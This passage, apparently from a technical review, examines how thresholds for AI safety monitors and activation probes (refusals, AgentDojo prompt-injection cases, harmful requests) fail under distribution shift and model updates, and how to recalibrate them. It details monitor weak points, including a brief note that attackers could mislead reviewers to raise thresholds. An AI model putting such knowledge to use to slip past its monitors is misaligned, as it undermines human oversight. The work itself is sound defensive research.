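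The bound explains the risk but rarely helps to set a threshold, because the distance it uses is impractical to estimate without knowing both distributions. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since it counts changes that only lower harmless scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces that distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is never larger and often much smaller. It is easy to calculate from two samples, but with twenty scores in each, a gap of around 0.25 is normal even if the distribution hasn't changed.

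Ramos and colleagues calculate how a change in the spread of scores affects the false-alarm rate. They assume that scores follow the absolute value of a normal distribution and set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. If new scores are 10% more spread out, the rate rises by about three percentage points, and this increase hardly depends on the number of calibration examples. By their formula, with thirty examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 15% rises from 15% to about 32%.

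### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao tested certified thresholds on four benchmarks. The monitors' targets were high-stakes inputs, requests that a model would refuse, AgentDojo cases in which an agent would carry out a planted instruction, and ST-WebAgentBench tasks that a browser agent would fail. "Harmless" here means that the target event didn't happen. Gao chose the lowest threshold that kept the false-positive rate within the limit with 95% confidence, then measured the results on test data. The table shows the results for the main activation monitor on each benchmark.

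| Benchmark | Independent harmless units | Limit | Threshold | Certified bound | False alarms on test | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 5% | largest | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 10% | 3rd largest | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 12th largest | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 28th largest | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
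| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2nd largest | 4.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5th largest | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | – | – | – |

None of the monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both limits. Gao distinguishes three possible causes: too little data to certify a threshold, too much overlap between the scores of the two classes, and a shift between calibration and test data.

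On ST-WebAgentBench, the procedure had too little data to set a threshold. Even a 10% limit requires 29 harmless units, and there were only 23, so the procedure abstained at both limits, although the monitor ranked tasks fairly well (AUROC .874). The monitor then raised no alarms, but Gao doesn't count this as a false-positive rate of zero.

On AgentDojo, the secondary monitor with an AUROC of .92 missed all 38 cases at the 5% false-alarm limit because the scores of the two classes overlapped too much. At the 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth largest of 100 harmless scores, which is about where a threshold for 5% false alarms would be with unlimited calibration data. The monitor still detected only four of the 38 cases. The test had two fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, but if the cases are independent, missing all 38 shows with 95% confidence that the detection rate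 at the 5% limit is below 8%.

Too little calibration data and overlapping scores both seem to have hurt the monitor on the refusal benchmark. Without the safety margin for certification, the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate detected 81.3% of refusals and gave 11.4% false alarms, so more calibration data might have brought the monitor close to both goals. At the 5% limit, it detected only 74.8% of refusals even without the margin, which suggests that the scores of refusals and non-refusals overlap.

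The clearest sign of a shift comes from AgentDojo, where a threshold certified to flag at most 8.9% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75 in the test set, or 18.7%. A certified bound can fail by chance, so Gao calculated how likely it is that at least 14 of 75 new scores would exceed the fifth largest of 100 calibration scores if all of them came from the same distribution. On average about four would exceed it, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.17%. A monitor that used only text and metadata flagged 15 of the 75, so the problem wasn't specific to activations. However, the calculation assumes that cases are independent. Calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, and if cases from one task tend to score alike, a mismatch of this size is less surprising.

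A change in the mix of tasks can be enough to shift the false-positive rate. At the 5% limit, both false alarms from the text-based monitor were on tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A company that deployed the monitor only in Slack might see the higher rate, although so few cases give only a rough estimate.

The fix depends on the cause. If no threshold qualifies, more harmless examples help. If the detection rate is poor even without a safety margin, the developer needs a better classifier. If the false alarm rate on new data is far above the certified bound, the developer needs calibration examples from the new traffic.

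### Two studies of transferred thresholds

With thresholds set on 100 harmful requests, Schwarz's main probes flagged most legitimate requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. A supplementary test shows that a larger calibration set doesn't prevent such failures. Schwarz fitted two more elaborate kinds of probe for each of three language models and set each threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 595 harmful requests. Schwarz then applied the six thresholds unchanged to the 70 matched pairs from the main test and to three more sets of pairs.

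| Data | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration requests | 95% | 0.2% |
| 70 pairs | 87% to 97% | 13% to 26% |
| 120 pairs | 72% to 88% | 5% to 13% |
| 217 pairs | 56% to 85% | 5% to 7% |
| 43 pairs | 77% to 91% | 9% to 14% |

With 595 examples, the confidence interval for the detection rate on similar requests is only about 93% to 97%, so sampling error can't explain a fall to 56%. In most cases misses and false alarms both increased, and moving the threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other. On the 70 pairs, the average of the two error rates was 9% to 14%. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of those pairs and tested them on the rest, the average was still 7% to 14%.

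These results may even overstate how well the probes would do on new data, because Schwarz picked the two kinds of probe after seeing that they ranked the matched pairs well. But language models wrote the pairs to be difficult, so error rates could be lower on ordinary traffic.

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied models that read both images and text. They trained probes on one benchmark, set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate there, and tested both on a second benchmark. They did this in both directions and at four layers, and the table shows the average of the eight results for each model.

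| | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms, original threshold | 35.2% | 33.6% |
| Harmful inputs detected, original threshold | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| False alarms, recalibrated | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Harmful inputs detected, recalibrated | 12.9% | 7.0% |

The false-positive rate differed greatly between the two directions, which the averages don't show. It was 2% to 14% for probes moved from VSCBench to MSSBench, and 55% to 79% for probes moved from MSSBench to VSCBench. A developer who had tested only the first direction might have concluded that the threshold transfers reasonably well.

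Zhang and colleagues recalibrated by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless scores on the new benchmark. They measured false alarms on the same examples, so the rate had to be close to 5%. The detection rates are more informative. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would detect 5% of the harmful ones, and the recalibrated probes did only a little better. Even the best threshold chosen with the test labels detected just 13.2% and 7.3%. Changing the threshold could not fix this because the probes no longer reliably ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones, with AUROCs between .48 and .67.

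Thresholds worked much better when the benchmark stayed the same. With 264 to 343 harmless calibration examples and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate on test images the probe had not seen was 2.2% to 6.7%.

### How many new examples a check needs

Suppose the developer of the invented guard collects 20 new harmless inputs to check a 5% limit, and the guard flags three. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the probability of three or more flags would be

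1 − (.95^20 + 20 · .05 · .95^19 + 190 · .05² · .95^18) = 7.5%

The measured rate is 15%, three times the limit, but at the usual 5% significance level the developer can't reject the claim that the guard meets the limit. Four flags would be enough to reject it, since the probability of four or more is 1.6% if the true rate is at the limit. The next table gives the number of flags needed for larger samples and the chance that the check detects a true rate of 10% or 20%.

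| New harmless inputs | Flags needed to reject a 5% rate | Chance of detecting a 10% rate | Chance of detecting a 20% rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 59% |
| 50 | 6 | 38% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 55% | over 99% |
| 200 | 16 | 86% | over 99% |

Twenty inputs are enough to find a gross failure like the one on VSCBench, but the developer needs about 200 for a good chance of noticing that the rate has doubled.

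Passing this check doesn't show that the guard meets the limit. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 new harmless inputs with no flags, or 93 with at most one flag. Many good guards fail these tests. A guard that truly flags 1% of harmless inputs passes the first test 55% of the time and the second 76% of the time.

Testing whether the inputs have changed since calibration takes a slightly different calculation. The threshold of .78 came from only twenty examples, so its true rate may have been above 5% from the start. If nothing has changed, three or more of 20 new inputs exceed the largest of the 20 old ones only when the three highest of all 40 scores are new. The probability of that is

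(20/40) · (19/39) · (18/38) = 11.5%

Three flags are therefore even weaker evidence of a shift than of a rate above 5%. Gao's figure of 0.17% for AgentDojo comes from the same kind of calculation.

The new examples also have to be independent of the training data. When one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks was split by the text of the request, 58.5% of the records shared an image with a record in another part of the split. On such a split, a probe for Qwen3-VL-8B detected 88.0% of harmful inputs at the 5% target, compared with 29.9% when the test contained only new images. Gao found that 207 of 969 test requests in the refusal benchmark also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered the detection rate at the 5% limit only from 71.9% to 70.7%.

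Developers who repeat the check have to allow for chance failures. A weekly test at the 5% level can fail two or three times a year even if the guard stays exactly at its limit. If developers use the new inputs to reset the threshold after a failed check, they need another set to test the new threshold.

### Recalibrating after a model update

An update to the language model can change a probe's scores even if the traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. That rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

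AUROC changed by less than .006 in all of these cases. Across all the layers tested, a warning rule based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the updates' harmful changes to the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's other rule worked better. It rescores stored harmless prompts and estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. In the first group of updates, it caught 91.8% of the harmful changes and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases.

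The repair takes little work if the developer has kept the calibration examples. They run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores, which requires no new labels. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair in detail, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

A developer with a small set should choose the new threshold by rank, as before. The new threshold has the same guarantee as the original if the stored prompts still resemble current traffic and nobody used them to train the updated model. The developer should also rescore the stored harmful examples, because the detection rate may have changed.

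Some updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least .05 in 43% to 54% of combinations, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores numbers in the model with fewer bits, it fell that much in 1% to 3%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones. Duan recommends revalidating monitors after any fine-tuning.

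Retraining the probe recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the ranking without labels in all 111 cases that needed it, by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones on the same prompts. But Shire and Kim found that such a map often leaves the threshold wrong. With one type of map, the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another in 13 of 27. A developer who realigns the activations should therefore set the threshold again afterward.

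### Weighting the calibration examples

If the mix of harmless inputs has changed in a known way, the developer can weight the old examples to match. Let w(x) be how common a harmless input x is now, divided by how common it was during calibration. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = (w(x) + W(x)) / (w(x) + W)

where W(x) is the total weight of the calibration examples that score at least as high as x, and W is the total weight of all of them. The guard flags x when p(x) is at most α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The average guarantee holds if the calibration examples are independent and the weights are correct.

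Suppose the invented input at .78 is a question about computer security, and such questions have become three times as common relative to other harmless requests. That example now has a weight of 3, and the other nineteen each have a weight of 1. An everyday request that scores .50 gets a p-value of (1 + 3)/(1 + 22), or 17%, instead of 9.5%. A new security question gets at least 3/(3 + 22), or 12%, no matter how high it scores, so with a 5% limit the guard can't flag any security question. The minimum is this high because one example is too little evidence of how harmless security questions score.

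In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This needs no safety labels but needs plenty of traffic from both periods, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of input that are absent from the calibration data. If every calibration example is in English, the developer can't estimate how harmless prompts in Yoruba will score by reweighting those examples.

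Another approach gives recent examples more weight without estimating how the inputs have changed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the average error rate then exceeds its target by at most

Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(R, Rⁱ), summed over the calibration examples

Here R is the list of all the scores, including the new input's, and Rⁱ is the same list after swapping the new input with calibration example i. The weight w̃ᵢ is example i's weight divided by the sum of 1 and the total weight. The bound is small if the heavily weighted examples are nearly exchangeable with the new input. The developer must fix the weights in advance and usually can't calculate the bound, because the distances are unknown. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the distance between the lists of scores is never larger than the distance between the lists of inputs, so a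 change in the inputs that doesn't change the scores doesn't increase the bound.

Small sets allow very little of this kind of weighting. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(W + 1), where W is the total weight, so a 5% limit requires W to be at least 19. If no example can have a weight above 1, twenty examples have a total weight of at most 20, and a developer can reduce it by only 1. Giving half of them a weight of 0.5 would reduce the total to 15, and the guard could no longer flag anything.

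### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

A developer who keeps receiving labels can adjust the threshold continuously. After each new harmless input, they update it by

t ← t + η · (e − α)

where e is 1 if the guard flagged the input and 0 if it didn't, and η controls the size of the steps. With α = .05 and η = .05, each false alarm raises the threshold by .0475 and each harmless input that passes lowers it by .0025. The two balance when one harmless input in twenty is a false alarm.

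Adding up N updates gives

(share flagged) − α = (final threshold − starting threshold) / (η · N)

The guard's scores never exceed 1, so no false alarm can occur once the threshold reaches 1, and the threshold can never rise above about 1.05. If it starts at .78, the share of harmless inputs flagged after N labeled inputs can exceed the target by at most .27/(.05 · N). That is 27 percentage points after 20 inputs and about half a percentage point after 1,000. This limit follows only from the arithmetic of the updates, so it holds however the inputs change.

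The method needs a steady supply of labels, including some for inputs the classifier doesn't flag. If people review only flagged inputs, every input they label harmless is a false alarm, so the threshold can only rise. Labeling a random sample of all traffic avoids this. The labels also have to be reliable, because an attacker who persuades reviewers that flagged attacks are harmless can push the threshold up.

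The result holds only on average over time. The threshold may be much too low one week and much too high the next, or it may flag one group of users far more often than another. The result also doesn't cover attacks at all. If harmless scores rise after a change in traffic, the threshold rises too, and the guard can miss more attacks while its false-positive rate stays on target.
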